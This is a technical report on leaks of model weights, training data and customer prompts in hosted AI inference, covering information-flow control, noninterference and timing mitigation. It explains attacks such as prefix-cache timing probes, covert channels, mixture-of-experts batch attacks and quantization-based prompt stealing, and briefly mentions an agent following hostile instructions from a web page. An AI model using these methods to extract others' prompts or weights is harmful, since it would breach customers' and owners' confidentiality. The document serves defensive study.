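# Information-flow control against leaks of model weights and data in hosted AI inference

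## What can leak from a hosted model, and to whom?

In hosted inference, a provider runs a trained AI model on its machines to answer requests that customers send over a network. Website chatbots and software that calls a model over the internet depend on it. This puts three secrets in one place. The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are its owner's main asset and are worth millions of dollars in training computation, according to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026). The training data may be private or licensed, and the weights retain traces of it. Customers' prompts and the model's answers may contain patient records or proprietary source code, and they pass through processors that all customers share.

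Information-flow control (IFC) methods label data and allow it to move only where the labels permit. To apply them to a model service, an engineer has to know every path by which information can move, including unintended ones. Many of the unintended paths exist because providers let customers share hardware to save money.

### The life of a request

A customer's program sends a prompt over an encrypted connection to the provider's gateway. A large service runs several copies of the model, each on its own group of GPUs (the processors that do most of the arithmetic), and the gateway chooses which copy handles the prompt. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes a typical cluster in which each copy has its own queue and the gateway favours a copy that can reuse earlier work on the same text.

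The next steps depend on the serving software. *Inside vLLM*, by Gordic, describes them for vLLM, an open-source serving engine. The engine splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that it represents as numbers. It gives the request an identifier, records the arrival time and puts the request in a waiting queue. In each processing step, a scheduler selects the requests to run, the GPU passes them all through the model together, and the engine adds the new tokens to the answers and checks whether any answer is complete.

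The requests that go through the model together form a batch. Batching is efficient because the GPU must load all the weights from memory even to produce one token, and the same load can serve many customers. After every step, the engine considers new requests alongside those already running, so a request can join a batch while another customer's answer is half finished. This is called continuous batching. Gordic explains that inside the GPU, the engine joins the texts of all these requests end to end into one long sequence. Position numbers and masks then restrict each request to its own tokens, so keeping customers' data separate at this point depends on the engine setting them correctly.

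A request passes through two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, many tokens in parallel, and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, since each depends on those before it. A long prompt may need several steps of prefill, and some providers run the two stages on separate machines. Most interactive services stream the answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it exists. As Yan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Mirage*, the customer can therefore measure the time to first token (TTFT), which mostly reflects queueing and prefill, and the gaps between later tokens, which mostly reflect decode.

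To produce a token, the model needs intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token before it. The engine computes these once and keeps them in the KV cache so it doesn't have to process the entire text again for every new token. vLLM divides this cache into blocks that hold the keys and values for 16 tokens each by default.

The engine can reuse the same stored results for a later request and skip prefill for any opening text the two prompts share. Prompts often open with identical text, such as an application's standing instructions, a long document or the earlier turns of a conversation. The match has to start at the first token, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. To find the match, vLLM computes a fingerprint, or hash, of each block from its tokens and the preceding block's hash, then looks for the longest run of hashes it already has.

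This is called prefix reuse, and it saves a lot of time. In *PrefixBench-H100*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) sent requests one at a time to a model of 7.6 billion parameters on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU running vLLM. When the requests shared an opening of 8,192 tokens, the median TTFT was 345 milliseconds without reuse and 53 milliseconds with it. With 2,048 shared tokens, the medians were 92 and 37 milliseconds, and with no shared opening both were about 25 milliseconds. The gap grows with the length of the text the engine can skip, and a customer can observe it just by timing responses.

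Sun and Xiao write the delay as a sum, which in slightly simplified form is

TTFT = *g* + (*r* + duration of the steps spent waiting) + (duration of the steps spent running)

Here *g* is the time spent in the gateway and on the network, and *r* is what remains of the current step when the request arrives. Other users' activity can affect more than one term of this sum. A busy queue lengthens the wait. All requests in a step start and finish together, so the step's length depends on the number of requests and the amount of text in each. If someone has already sent a prompt with the same opening, fewer tokens remain to be computed, so the running time is shorter.

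Prefix reuse is standard in commercial services. OpenAI turns it on by default, requires at least 1,024 tokens of prompt on its recent models, and keeps an entry eligible for reuse for at least 30 minutes. It also charges a tenth or less of the normal input price for reused tokens on those models and reports their number, so a customer can detect a cache hit as clearly from the bill as from the response time. Confidentiality depends on whose earlier request can produce the hit. Sun and Xiao report that providers now confine sharing to a single account, and Microsoft's *prompt caching* page gives the equivalent rule for its Azure cloud, where separate subscriptions do not share a cache.

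### Who may see what

*Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) identifies three parties to any inference computation. The model owner wants to keep the weights and architecture secret from the other two. The customer wants the same for prompts and answers. The service provider, which operates the machines, wants to be able to assure both that it cannot see what they want kept secret. Three other parties matter because they can attack the system from outside: other customers, anyone watching the network, and whoever supplied the model file, if that was not the owner. For almost all six parties, what they are allowed to see differs from what they can access in an ordinary deployment.

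| Party | May see weights? | May see training data? | May see a customer's prompts and answers? | Can observe in an ordinary deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Yes | Yes | Only by agreement | Everything, if it also runs the service |
| Machine operator | No | No | No | The machines' memory and power use |
| The customer | No | No | Its own | Its own answers, their timing, its bill |
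| Other customers | No | No | No | Their own answers, timing and bills |
| Network observer | No | No | No | Size and timing of encrypted traffic |
| Supplier of the model file | Those it supplied | Its own | No | Nothing directly, but its file runs inside the service |

One company can fill several of these roles. A firm that sells access to its own model from its own data centre is both owner and operator, and a customer that adapts a model to private data becomes the owner of the adapted version. Conversely, Cohere's *Security Model* divides the operator's side into the supplier of the computers, the software layer that loads and runs the model, and the company that assembles the service, any of which could read customers' data in a conventional deployment.

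The machine operator is the hardest party to exclude because the processor needs both the customer's data and the owner's weights in readable form to run inference. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged methods for computing on encrypted data too immature for inference at the required scale and speed. An administrator with full privileges can therefore inspect memory and extract prompts or weights, a danger that *LLMs in Cloud* identifies. The usual defense is an enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), which is hardware that shields a running program's memory even from the operating system and the people who control it. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest that the owner may want to prevent even itself from having direct access to the weights, starting when training begins.

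"Other customers" can include several parties using the same account. Sun and Xiao observe that resellers pool many users behind one account. A thief may also hold a valid key to the account, and an AI agent working for its rightful owner may follow hostile instructions it found on a web page. A provider that separates customers only by account treats all of these as one trusted user.

The supplier of the model file sees nothing of the running service, but it can tamper with what it delivers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts malicious code in a supplier's model or component as a supply-chain attack. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), which concerns models on personal computers, includes among its attackers a malicious model provider that could supply a malformed file to compromise the program that loads it. A data centre that loads files from outside faces the same risk.

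### Five kinds of channel

The most obvious way for information to leak from a hosted model is through its answers. In model extraction, an attacker sends enough queries to reconstruct the model, or part of it, from the answers. Membership inference targets the training data instead, and reveals whether a particular record was in it. This can be harmful even when the record's contents stay secret. NIST gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where learning that someone's record is in the data reveals that they have the disease.

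Information can also move inside the computation, from a value that depends on a secret to one that should not. In a model server, for example, a fault in the masks that separate the requests in a batch could let one client's data into another client's response. A program can also leak a secret without copying it, if the secret determines which branch the program takes and the choice of branch reveals it. IFC is well suited to these flows because they pass through program variables, which can be labeled.

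Response timing can reveal information even when no data is sent to the wrong person. If a librarian fetches an obscure book from the returns trolley instead of the stacks, the reader who asked for it can tell that somebody else had it recently. Similarly, a fast first token after a long prompt suggests that somebody else recently sent much the same text. Encrypted traffic also still exposes a few things to a network observer, including timing, message sizes and the name of the model in use. Cohere lists all three as a remaining risk of its enclave-based service.

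Data from a request can also remain after the request ends. vLLM returns the request's cache blocks to the free pool, but by design their contents stay usable until the engine needs the space, because prefix reuse depends on them. Other data remains by accident. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* treats prompt text left in a program's memory after inference and prompt text that ends up on disk as separate confidentiality failures.

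Finally, the physical effects of computation can leak information. A processor's power draw, for example, varies with the numbers it handles. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work that recovered models' weights or architecture from electromagnetic signals and power consumption, and reconstructed users' queries from power measurements. An attacker has to place a sensor near the machine or gain access to one already inside it, so the operator is a more likely attacker than a distant customer.

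Real leaks often combine these. The prefix cache reveals another request because stored results stay in memory and reusing them makes the reply measurably faster. An engineer can stop the leak either by refusing to reuse the stored results or by delaying the reply until it takes as long as a cache miss, and the two remedies have very different drawbacks.

### Side channels and covert channels

Security researchers classify unintended channels by whether anyone is sending information on purpose. In a side channel no one is, and the victim leaks information through ordinary activity. TechTarget's *What is a side-channel attack?* compares this to working out where a person has driven from measurements of the car instead of following it. The formal definition in NIST's *Side-Channel Attack* entry comes from cryptography and covers leakage through timing, power consumption and electromagnetic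 or acoustic emissions.

Debenedetti and colleagues extend the term "side channel" to leaks through the components around a model. One of their examples is a filter that stops a model from repeating its training data word for word. When the filter blocks an output, it confirms that the text was in the training set, which the model alone would not reveal. They used this behaviour to extract private cryptographic keys that the model itself need not have memorised. The attack required only queries, with no physical measurements.

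NIST's *covert channel* entry describes "two cooperating entities" who transfer information against the system's security policy, although neither exceeds its own access rights. They can do this through timing, as NIST's *covert timing channel* entry describes, when one party varies its use of a shared resource and the other watches its own response times change. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) demonstrates a covert channel on GPUs. Two programs that had no permission to communicate ran on the same chip and signalled through the circuitry that fetches data from memory, with the sender doing nothing when it wanted to send a 0.

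The same hardware can serve as a side channel or a covert channel, as the prefix cache shows. A customer who guesses at a stranger's prompt and times the reply is using a side channel. If a tampered component inside the service placed prearranged prompt openings in the cache, and an accomplice outside tested which of them came back quickly, the cache would become a covert channel carrying one bit for each opening tested. The two need different defences because a deliberate sender can pick the clearest signal available and repeat it until the message gets through, whereas the victim of a side channel leaks only what its normal work exposes. A provider can sometimes rely on guessing being difficult to limit a side channel, but if it cannot remove a covert channel, it has to work out how many bits per second the channel can carry.

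## What does information-flow control guarantee, and where does it stop?

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) posed the problem behind IFC for a situation much like hosted inference. A customer gives private data to a service, which may be a proprietary program with secrets of its own. Access controls can stop the service from touching anything else the customer owns, but the service can still pass on the data it was given. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem. He noticed that leaks are harder to contest than wrong answers, because a customer can show wrong answers to someone but usually has no sign that data has leaked.

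Lampson listed the escape routes he could think of and sorted them into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the service can write and an outsider can later read, such as a file. Some are less obvious. If the system refuses to let two programs open the same file at once, the service can signal a bit by holding a file open, and an accomplice can read the bit by trying to open it. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service's owner has to receive, such as the bill. Lampson thought a strict format could cut the leak through a bill to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that getting it to zero would take much more. Covert channels, in his sense, are effects that nobody intended to carry information at all, such as the load the service puts on the machine. With suitable coding, a message gets through however faint the effect, though perhaps very slowly. (Later usage counts storage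 channels as covert too, which is why the prefix cache qualifies.)

Under Lampson's strict rules, a confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next, and any program it calls must be confined or trusted. The customer must determine everything the service puts into the legitimate and covert channels. The customer therefore works out the bill in advance from a published tariff, and the service can only accept or refuse the job. To control the load on the machine, the operating system must slow the program down or generate fake disk traffic until the program's behaviour matches what the customer specified. Lampson expected this to be inefficient and offered a less demanding option, which is to accept some leakage but limit the channel's capacity. A model server that reuses prefixes between calls breaks the no-memory rule by design, and a bill that reports reused tokens breaks the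 billing rule.

Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, point out that access control and encryption do not directly address where information flows. Access control limits who may open a file, and encryption limits who can read it in transit, but neither restricts what a program does with the contents after legitimately reading them. Information-flow control attaches restrictions to the data and to everything a program computes from it.

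### A tax service with two secrets

In *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, Myers and Liskov describe a case in which both sides have data to protect. Bob wants to prepare his tax return with a program called WebTax, which combines his figures with a private database that belongs to a firm, Preparer, and might contain secret methods for minimizing tax. Bob does not trust WebTax with his figures, and Preparer wants to keep its database secret except for what the finished tax form reflects. In hosted inference, the prompt corresponds to Bob's figures, the weights to the database, and the model's answer to the tax form.

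Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out the mathematical structure of the labels that could protect both of them. Every piece of data belongs to a class, and a relation *A* ⊑ *B* means that information in class *A* may flow into class *B*. Any two classes have a join, *A* ⊔ *B*, the least restrictive class that both may flow into. Anything a program computes from data in *A* and data in *B* belongs to the join. A finite set of classes with these properties and a lowest class forms a lattice. The smallest useful lattice has two classes, public and secret, with flow allowed only from public to secret. In one of Denning's larger examples, the classes are combinations of medical, financial and criminal records, and a summary that draws on medical and financial records may go only to places cleared for both.

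The relation is transitive, so if data may flow from *A* to *B* and from *B* to *C*, it may flow from *A* to *C*. A sequence of permitted operations therefore cannot produce a forbidden flow, so an engineer can check a program one operation at a time.

Denning's scheme assumes that everyone accepts the same classification, which suits an army better than it suits Bob and a tax firm. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, replaced the single classification with labels made of separate policies. Each policy names an owner and the readers whom that owner allows. Bob's figures carry the label {Bob: Bob}, meaning that Bob owns the policy and only Bob may read. The database carries {Preparer: Preparer}. When WebTax combines them, the result carries both policies:

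{Bob: Bob} ⊔ {Preparer: Preparer} = {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}

A reader must satisfy every policy in the label, so at this point nobody may read the result. WebTax can still compute with it, because data leaks only when it leaves the system. At each exit, the system compares the data's label with the exit's label. An open network connection has the empty label { }, which is less restrictive than {Bob: Bob}, so WebTax cannot send Bob's figures, or anything it derived from them, over that connection.

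These guarantees assume a machine that enforces the labels. Myers and Liskov warn that if WebTax ran on a computer under Bob's complete control, he could steal the database. In hosted inference, the firm's side controls the computer instead, so Bob can rely on his label only if he has some reason to believe that the operator has not switched off enforcement.

### Leaking a bit through a branch

Suppose WebTax also sets the fee, which the firm reads from the bill:

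    fee := 10
    if income > 100000 then fee := 20

The firm learns one bit about Bob's income, which side of 100,000 it falls on, even though neither line copies the income into the fee. Denning separates explicit flows, where a program transfers a value or something derived from it, from implicit flows, where a secret determines whether an assignment takes place. An implicit flow occurs even when the program skips the assignment, because the firm learns as much from a fee of 10 as from a fee of 20.

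The solution is to label the program's current position as well as its data. Denning credits this idea to Fenton, who built it into an abstract computer called the Data Mark Machine. When the program enters a branch, the machine joins the condition's label to the position's label, and it restores the old label when the program leaves the branch. An assignment inside the branch is legal only if both the value's label and the position's label may flow to the destination. Here, assigning 20 to the fee is illegal because the position carries {Bob: Bob} and the firm reads the fee, even though the number 20 is not secret.

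Taint tracking can apply such rules while a program runs or beforehand. Dynamic tracking marks values during the run, so it precisely tracks the path the program takes but misses the others. A simple tracker that marks the fee as secret only when the second line changes it will leave a fee of 10 unmarked and let it through, which tells the firm that Bob's income is low. Halting the program at the illegal assignment also leaks his income because, as Myers and Liskov observed in 1997, a failed check can itself communicate the secret. In this case, a missing bill would mean a high income. Fenton's machine, whose variables have fixed labels, silently skips the forbidden assignment and continues. Everyone then pays 10, which leaks nothing but is the wrong fee for some of them.

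Static tracking examines all branches before the program runs. A failure at that stage reveals nothing about Bob, because his data has not arrived yet, and the finished program runs no slower. Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* gave a procedure simple enough for most compilers of the time to include. It can prove that no supposedly public result depends on confidential input.

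Static checks can raise false alarms. If both lines set the fee to 10, the fee would reveal nothing, yet the rule would still reject the program. False alarms are a particular problem with neural networks, where most numbers depend on most earlier ones, so labels accumulate until nobody may read the output. Static analysis is more useful there for showing that two inputs, such as two customers' requests in the same batch, are never combined.

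### Noninterference

Label rules are a procedure, and a procedure needs a statement of what it achieves. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied the standard one. They model a system as a machine with a state. Users issue commands that change the state, and an output function gives what each user sees. Take any sequence of commands *w*, and let purge_G(*w*) be the same sequence with every command from a group of users *G* deleted. The group does not interfere with a user *u* if, for every *w*,

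out_u(*w*) = out_u(purge_G(*w*))

In other words, *u* sees exactly what it would have seen if the group had done nothing. If *G* is all other customers of a model service and *u* is Bob, the formula requires Bob's answers to be the same as if he were the only customer.

For a single program, the more convenient version compares two runs. Let *p* be the public input, let *s* and *s′* be two possible values of the secret, and let *view* be everything the observer gets to see:

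*view*(*p*, *s*) = *view*(*p*, *s′*) for all *p*, *s* and *s′*

Any two runs that differ only in secrets must look the same to the observer. The fee program fails this test because incomes of 50,000 and 150,000 produce different bills. Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so for them the test must compare how likely each view is under different secrets.

The guarantee is unusually strong because it holds regardless of the attacker's skill or computing power, since identical views give the attacker nothing to analyse. Observing individual runs cannot establish it, however many look harmless, because it covers every pair of runs. Work on it therefore relies heavily on proof.

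The weak point of noninterference is its definition of what users can observe. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that the output function contains all the information the system gives to users. They accepted that users might learn things in other ways but did not try to describe those ways. A proof of noninterference therefore covers only the observations its author included, and it may not cover what a customer can learn by timing responses.

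### Why the owner has to release every answer

Whether a model service can satisfy the formula depends on what the secret *s* is. The requirement is reasonable if *s* is the other customers' prompts and Bob is the observer, because the service doesn't need their text to answer him. But if *s* is the weights, Bob's answers would have to be the same for any weights, so a trained model would have to give the same replies as a file of random numbers. No useful service can meet that condition. The tax firm has the same problem, since Bob would have no reason to use it if the form did not depend on its database.

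Every answer therefore starts with both labels, the customer's and the owner's, and the customer cannot read it until the owner's policy comes off. Removing a policy in this way is declassification. Under the rule of Myers and Liskov, a program may weaken only the policies of parties on whose behalf it acts. In symbols, it may change a label *L*₁ to *L*₂ if

*L*₁ ⊑ *L*₂ ⊔ *L*_A

where *L*_A holds, for each party whose authority the program has, a policy with that party as owner and no readers. WebTax acts for Preparer, so *L*_A is {Preparer: }. It can turn {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer} into {Bob: Bob}, because on the right-hand side Bob's policy is still there and Preparer's has become stricter. If WebTax tried to drop Bob's policy in order to show the firm his figures, nothing on the right would cover that policy and the check would fail.

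Myers and Liskov recommend giving the firm's authority only to a small routine that releases the finished form, and running the rest of WebTax with no authority. A bug elsewhere in the program then cannot release the database. The equivalent in a model server would be a short piece of code that sends tokens to the customer. The scheduler, the cache and the logging code would handle data derived from the weights but have no authority to release it. This is a substantial gain for the owner, who would only have to watch the code that sends tokens.

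The rule cannot determine whether a given release is wise. Myers and Liskov give several examples of releases in their two papers, each with its own justification. The tax firm can charge a fee per form that exceeds the value of what Bob could learn about the database from that form. In a medical study, researchers publish their results because there are too many patients for anyone to extract information about an individual. A password checker returns yes or no for each guess, and although an exhaustive search could recover the password file, the programmer decides that a single reply reveals little enough. Each justification depends on how much information the release reveals. For a hosted model, the price per token corresponds to the fee, and whether it is high enough depends on how much of the weights a persistent customer can recover from the answers.

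### Leaving out the clock

WebTax could pass every check so far and still take longer over some returns than others. Most work on IFC sets such timing leaks aside. Denning excluded covert channels such as system load, and Myers and Liskov left out timing channels as harder to control. They are hard to control partly because labels belong to values in a program, while running time also depends on things outside the program's text, such as the contents of the processor's caches and the machine's other work.

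The other part is that a stricter definition would forbid many more programs. If running time counted as part of the view, a loop could no longer run once for each of Bob's receipts unless something hid how long it took. *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, by Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, discusses the extreme case, a program that may never finish. The usual definition ignores leaks through whether a program finishes, so that it can allow loops whose ending may depend on a secret. A program that produces output as it runs can leak far more than the one bit of whether it finishes. For example, a program could print 1, 2, 3 and so on, and hang when it reaches the secret number. The last number on the screen would then reveal the whole secret.

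Streamed answers expose the same kind of progress to the customer. Yet Moore, Askarov and Chong found in *Precise Enforcement of Progress-Sensitive Security* that most mechanisms for programming languages allowed any amount of leakage through progress, and that the techniques that did limit it were too restrictive.

A timing-sensitive form of noninterference puts the clock into the view. The observer now sees a list of outputs with their times,

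*view* = (*o*₁, *t*₁), (*o*₂, *t*₂), (*o*₃, *t*₃), …

and the whole list has to be the same for every value of the secret. Engineers can achieve this by writing code that takes equally long whatever the secret is, or by holding each output back until a moment that does not depend on the secret. A proof about the code's own running time also needs a description of the hardware. Zhang, Askarov and Myers (2012), in *Language-based control and mitigation of timing channels*, designed a programming language whose correctly typed programs provably leak only a bounded amount through timing. To do so they had to spell out what they assumed about features such as instruction caches, and the guarantee does not carry over to a chip that breaks those assumptions.

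If WebTax released each form only after the longest time any form could take, the delay would reveal nothing. Wei, Harris and colleagues report in *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels* that padding to the worst case closes the channel in theory, but adds tremendous overhead outside small programs such as encryption routines. For a chatbot, the worst case is the longest answer the service permits, so even a one-word reply would have to wait as long as that answer takes.

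### Counting the leak in bits

Lampson's less demanding option was to limit the leak instead of removing it. An observer who sees one of *n* possible outcomes learns at most log₂ *n* bits about the secret, because an observation cannot carry more information than the uncertainty about its outcome, which is greatest when all *n* outcomes are equally likely. Seeing the outcome also multiplies the chance of guessing the secret in one try by at most *n*. Over *k* observations there are *n*^*k* possible sequences, so the limit on information becomes *k* log₂ *n* bits.

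Bob's bill had two possible fees and could reveal one bit. The password checker also has two possible replies, so a single guess can reveal at most one bit on average. If a million passwords are equally likely, the average is only about 0.00002 bits, because the reply is almost certain to be no.

If a service replies within eight seconds, a customer who measures to the millisecond can distinguish 8,000 arrival times, so the timing of each reply can leak at most about 13 bits. If the server releases replies only at one, two, four or eight seconds after the request, there are four possible times and the limit falls to two bits. Over a thousand requests, the limit is 2,000 bits instead of about 13,000. The added delay is moderate, because a reply that takes more than a second to produce arrives in at most twice that time.

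A limit in bits restricts how much information leaks, but not which information. Suppose the server rounds the H100 delays from earlier up to 100, 200 or 400 milliseconds. With an opening of 8,192 tokens, a cache hit (53 milliseconds) becomes 100 and a miss (345) becomes 400, so one request still reveals whether somebody had sent that text. With an opening of 2,048 tokens, the medians of 37 and 92 milliseconds both become 100, and the difference disappears. The limit is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, in both cases, and a stranger needs only one bit to learn whether a particular document has been through the service.

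### Predicting the delay

Another drawback of rounding is that the limit grows with every request. Random delays do not solve this, since an attacker who can repeat a measurement can average out the noise. They also need tuning to each program. Wei and colleagues tested random delays against an attacker who gets three guesses at a program's secret input based on its running time. A scheme fitted to a program that analyses graphs cut the attacker's average success from 56.5% to 17%. When they applied the same scheme to a web browser, the attacker still succeeded 41.5% of the time.

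In *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010) proposed a way to provably limit how much information a service leaks through the timing of its outputs. A component called a mitigator receives the outputs and delays them to keep the leak within the limit. It needs no knowledge of how the service works inside. Their general class of mitigators can meet any limit an engineer chooses, but they reduce performance.

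In the common version, the mitigator first predicts that an output will be ready every *q* seconds and schedules releases to match. If an output is ready early, the mitigator holds it until the scheduled time. If no output is ready in time, the prediction has failed, and the interval doubles to 2*q* from then on, then to 4*q* after the next failure. An observer who knows the rule can predict every release except at a failure, so only the failures carry information.

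There cannot be many of them. Each interval is twice as long as the last, so in a total time *T* there is room for at most log₂(*T*/*q* + 1) failures. Each failure falls on one of at most *T*/*q* possible moments or does not happen at all. Multiplying the number of failures by the bits needed to place each one gives

leak ≤ (log₂(*T*/*q* + 1))² bits

With *q* at a tenth of a second, the limit is about 390 bits after a day and about 800 after a year. Without the mitigator, a service that answered ten requests a second and leaked one bit per answer would leak 864,000 bits in a day. The limit applies when there is always a request waiting, or when the observer already knows when there is none.

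The mitigator can add long delays. If the first request takes 30 seconds, the mitigator's predictions fail at 0.1 seconds, at 0.3, at 0.7 and so on, and it releases the answer after 51.1 seconds. By then the interval has grown to 25.6 seconds, and it applies to every later customer, including one whose answer was ready at once. A provider could reduce these delays by making separate predictions for different kinds of request, as long as it sorts them only by facts the observer already knows. For instance, a customer knows the length of its own prompt, so a schedule based on that length reveals nothing new to the customer. But someone watching the encrypted connection may not know the length, and the same schedule could reveal it.

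A small total leak can still expose particular people. Wei and colleagues also tried predictive mitigation on the Chrome browser, with an attacker who had to work out which of 200 popular websites a victim was visiting. Identifying one site out of 200 takes less than eight bits. The mitigation reduced the attacker's average success rate with three guesses to 10.7%, but for close to 9% of the sites, the attacker still succeeded more than 90% of the time. These sites had loading times near a point where the mitigator doubles its estimate. Small variations put the loading time below that point on some visits and above it on others, and the resulting mixture of short and long delays makes the site recognisable. Some inputs were easier to recognise with the mitigation than without it, and Wei and colleagues found it difficult to predict which ones.

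## Can one customer's request affect another's answer in the same batch?

Other customers' requests can affect the timing of Bob's answer. They might also change the answer itself, because the GPU computes it in the same pass as theirs. If they do, noninterference between customers fails even for an observer who can't measure timing, and Bob can try to infer what another customer sent from small changes in his own output.

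On paper this cannot happen in an ordinary model. A batch is a table of numbers, or matrix, with one row for each token. Suppose two users have one token each, with two numbers per token, and the next layer multiplies the matrix by a table of weights *W*:

    user 1:  (−0.12, 0.88)        W  =    1    2
    user 2:  ( 0.60, 0.35)               −1    1

Each number in the result combines one row of the batch with one column of *W*. User 1 gets −0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × (−1) = −1.00 and −0.12 × 2 + 0.88 × 1 = 0.64. User 2 gets 0.25 and 1.55 in the same way. User 1's sums don't include user 2's numbers, so user 1's row is the same whoever shares the batch. Most other steps treat each number separately. Attention, the step in which a token draws on earlier tokens, combines rows, but the masks limit it to rows from the same request.

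The rows stop being independent when a step uses a quantity that depends on the whole batch. Engineers usually add such steps to save time or memory.

### Competing for experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Mixtral, an open model, has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token. Some experts are more popular than others, so many implementations cap the number of tokens that each one accepts in a pass. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual formula for the cap:

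capacity = round(*k* · *C* · *B* · *T* / *n*)

Here *B* is the number of requests, *T* the number of tokens in each, *n* the number of experts, *k* the number of experts per token, and *C* a factor that allows for uneven demand. With a cap, requests compete for places. Suppose two requests have two tokens each, every expert has room for two tokens, and the router ranks the first expert highest for all four tokens. A router that works through the batch in order gives both places to the first request. The second request's tokens skip that expert, which may change that request's answer.

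Hayes and colleagues tried this on Mixtral with the prompt "Solve the following equation: 1+1=". They put the target last in a batch of eight, filled the other seven places with their own text, and changed that text at random, keeping the changes that hurt the target's answer. After 60 rounds, their tokens had filled every slot at one expert, including the only one the target had held, and the model's most likely next token changed from 2 to 1. This was a toy setting in which they had to add a cap on the number of tokens each expert accepts, because Mixtral has none by default. The attack failed when each expert had room for at least half the tokens in the batch.

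Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, used the same competition to read a stranger's prompt rather than change the answer. They studied expert-choice routing, where each expert picks the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch until it is full. If an attacker guesses the victim's next token correctly and puts the same text before it, the guess and the real token get exactly the same score. The attacker fills the expert's list with other text until only one place remains for the two of them, and the software breaks the tie by position in the batch. The attacker sends the batch twice, with the guess before the victim's message and then after it. If the guess is right, the order determines whether the expert processes it, but if it is wrong, one token outscores the other and the order makes no difference.

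An attacker can confirm a guess at a complete prompt with two queries or, without a guess, recover the prompt one token at a time. On the first two layers of Mixtral, modified to use expert-choice routing, Yona and colleagues fully recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words, letter by letter, with about 100 queries per letter. They needed a copy of the model, control over the order of the batch, and the victim's message in the same batch every time. They also rounded the router's numbers to make ties more common. In the general method, the attacker interprets the output by trying every combination of experts on the local copy. There are 65,536 combinations for two layers of eight experts and more than four billion for four layers. Yona and colleagues considered the attack infeasible against real systems.

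Routing is still worth protecting because it depends closely on the text. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct text using only the record of which experts each token went to. It recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. Another customer in the same batch sees far less than that complete record.

Removing the cap ends the competition but takes some extra memory and computation. Hayes and colleagues also suggest shuffling the batch or raising *C*, which makes the attack harder without ruling it out. Loading expert weights slows inference, and when the tokens in a batch need many different experts, the GPU has to load nearly all of them. To reduce this loading, *XShare* (2026) chooses a subset of experts for the whole batch and routes each token only within that subset. One customer's routing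 then depends on the neighbours again, even with no cap on any expert. *BASE* (2026) is another batch-aware method for choosing experts.

### One range for everybody

Quantization saves memory and time by storing numbers with fewer bits, for example as whole numbers from 0 to 255. To do this, the software needs to know the range that the numbers cover. Static quantization fixes the range in advance from sample data, while dynamic quantization measures it during each pass. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, give the formulas for the dynamic case. From the largest and smallest number in the matrix, the software computes a scale α and a zero point β, then rounds every number *x* to a whole number *q*:

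α = (max − min) / 255

β = −round(min / α)

*q* = round(*x*/α + β), limited to the range 0 to 255

Later steps convert *q* back to (*q* − β) · α. If the software takes the maximum and minimum over the whole batch, the rounding of each user's numbers depends on every user's numbers. The table applies the formulas to the matrix product above, first with user 2's original input and then with a more extreme one, while user 1's input stays the same.

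| | User 2 sends (0.60, 0.35) | User 2 sends (8.5, 7.5) |
|---|---|---|
| User 2's row after the product | 0.25, 1.55 | 1.0, 24.5 |
| User 1's row after the product | −1.00, 0.64 | −1.00, 0.64 |
| Scale α | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Zero point β | 100 | 10 |
| User 1's rounded values | 0, 164 | 0, 16 |
| User 1's values as later steps read them | −1.00, 0.64 | −1.00, 0.60 |

User 2's value of 24.5 makes the range ten times wider, which changes user 1's value from 0.64 to 0.60. This error then passes through the following layers to user 1's output.

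The error reveals only user 2's extremes, but every layer has its own range, and together the layers produce a pattern nearly unique to the hidden token. Foerster and colleagues exploited this by guessing and checking. Their attacker generates text in the same batch as the victim and records the probability the model gives its most likely token. The attacker then reruns that step on a copy of the model, trying candidates for the victim's token, most likely first, until the probability matches to within a millionth.

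The attack recovered 99.6% to 100% of the victim's tokens in the trials that finished within four hours, using batches of two and models of 1 million to 135 million parameters. For the two general-purpose models, at least 88 of 100 trials finished, and the attack needed about 1,000 to 1,300 candidates per token, compared with roughly 25,000 for random guessing. For a model trained only on children's stories, most trials on other kinds of text ran out of time because the model's predictions no longer narrowed the search.

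Live services are noisier. Foerster and colleagues sent the same short prompt to a commercial provider 20 times, using the setting that should always select the most likely token, and the reported probabilities varied from run to run. This variation could hide the signal, and an attacker would find it harder to average out than timing noise, because each token of the victim's answer normally goes through the decode stage only once.

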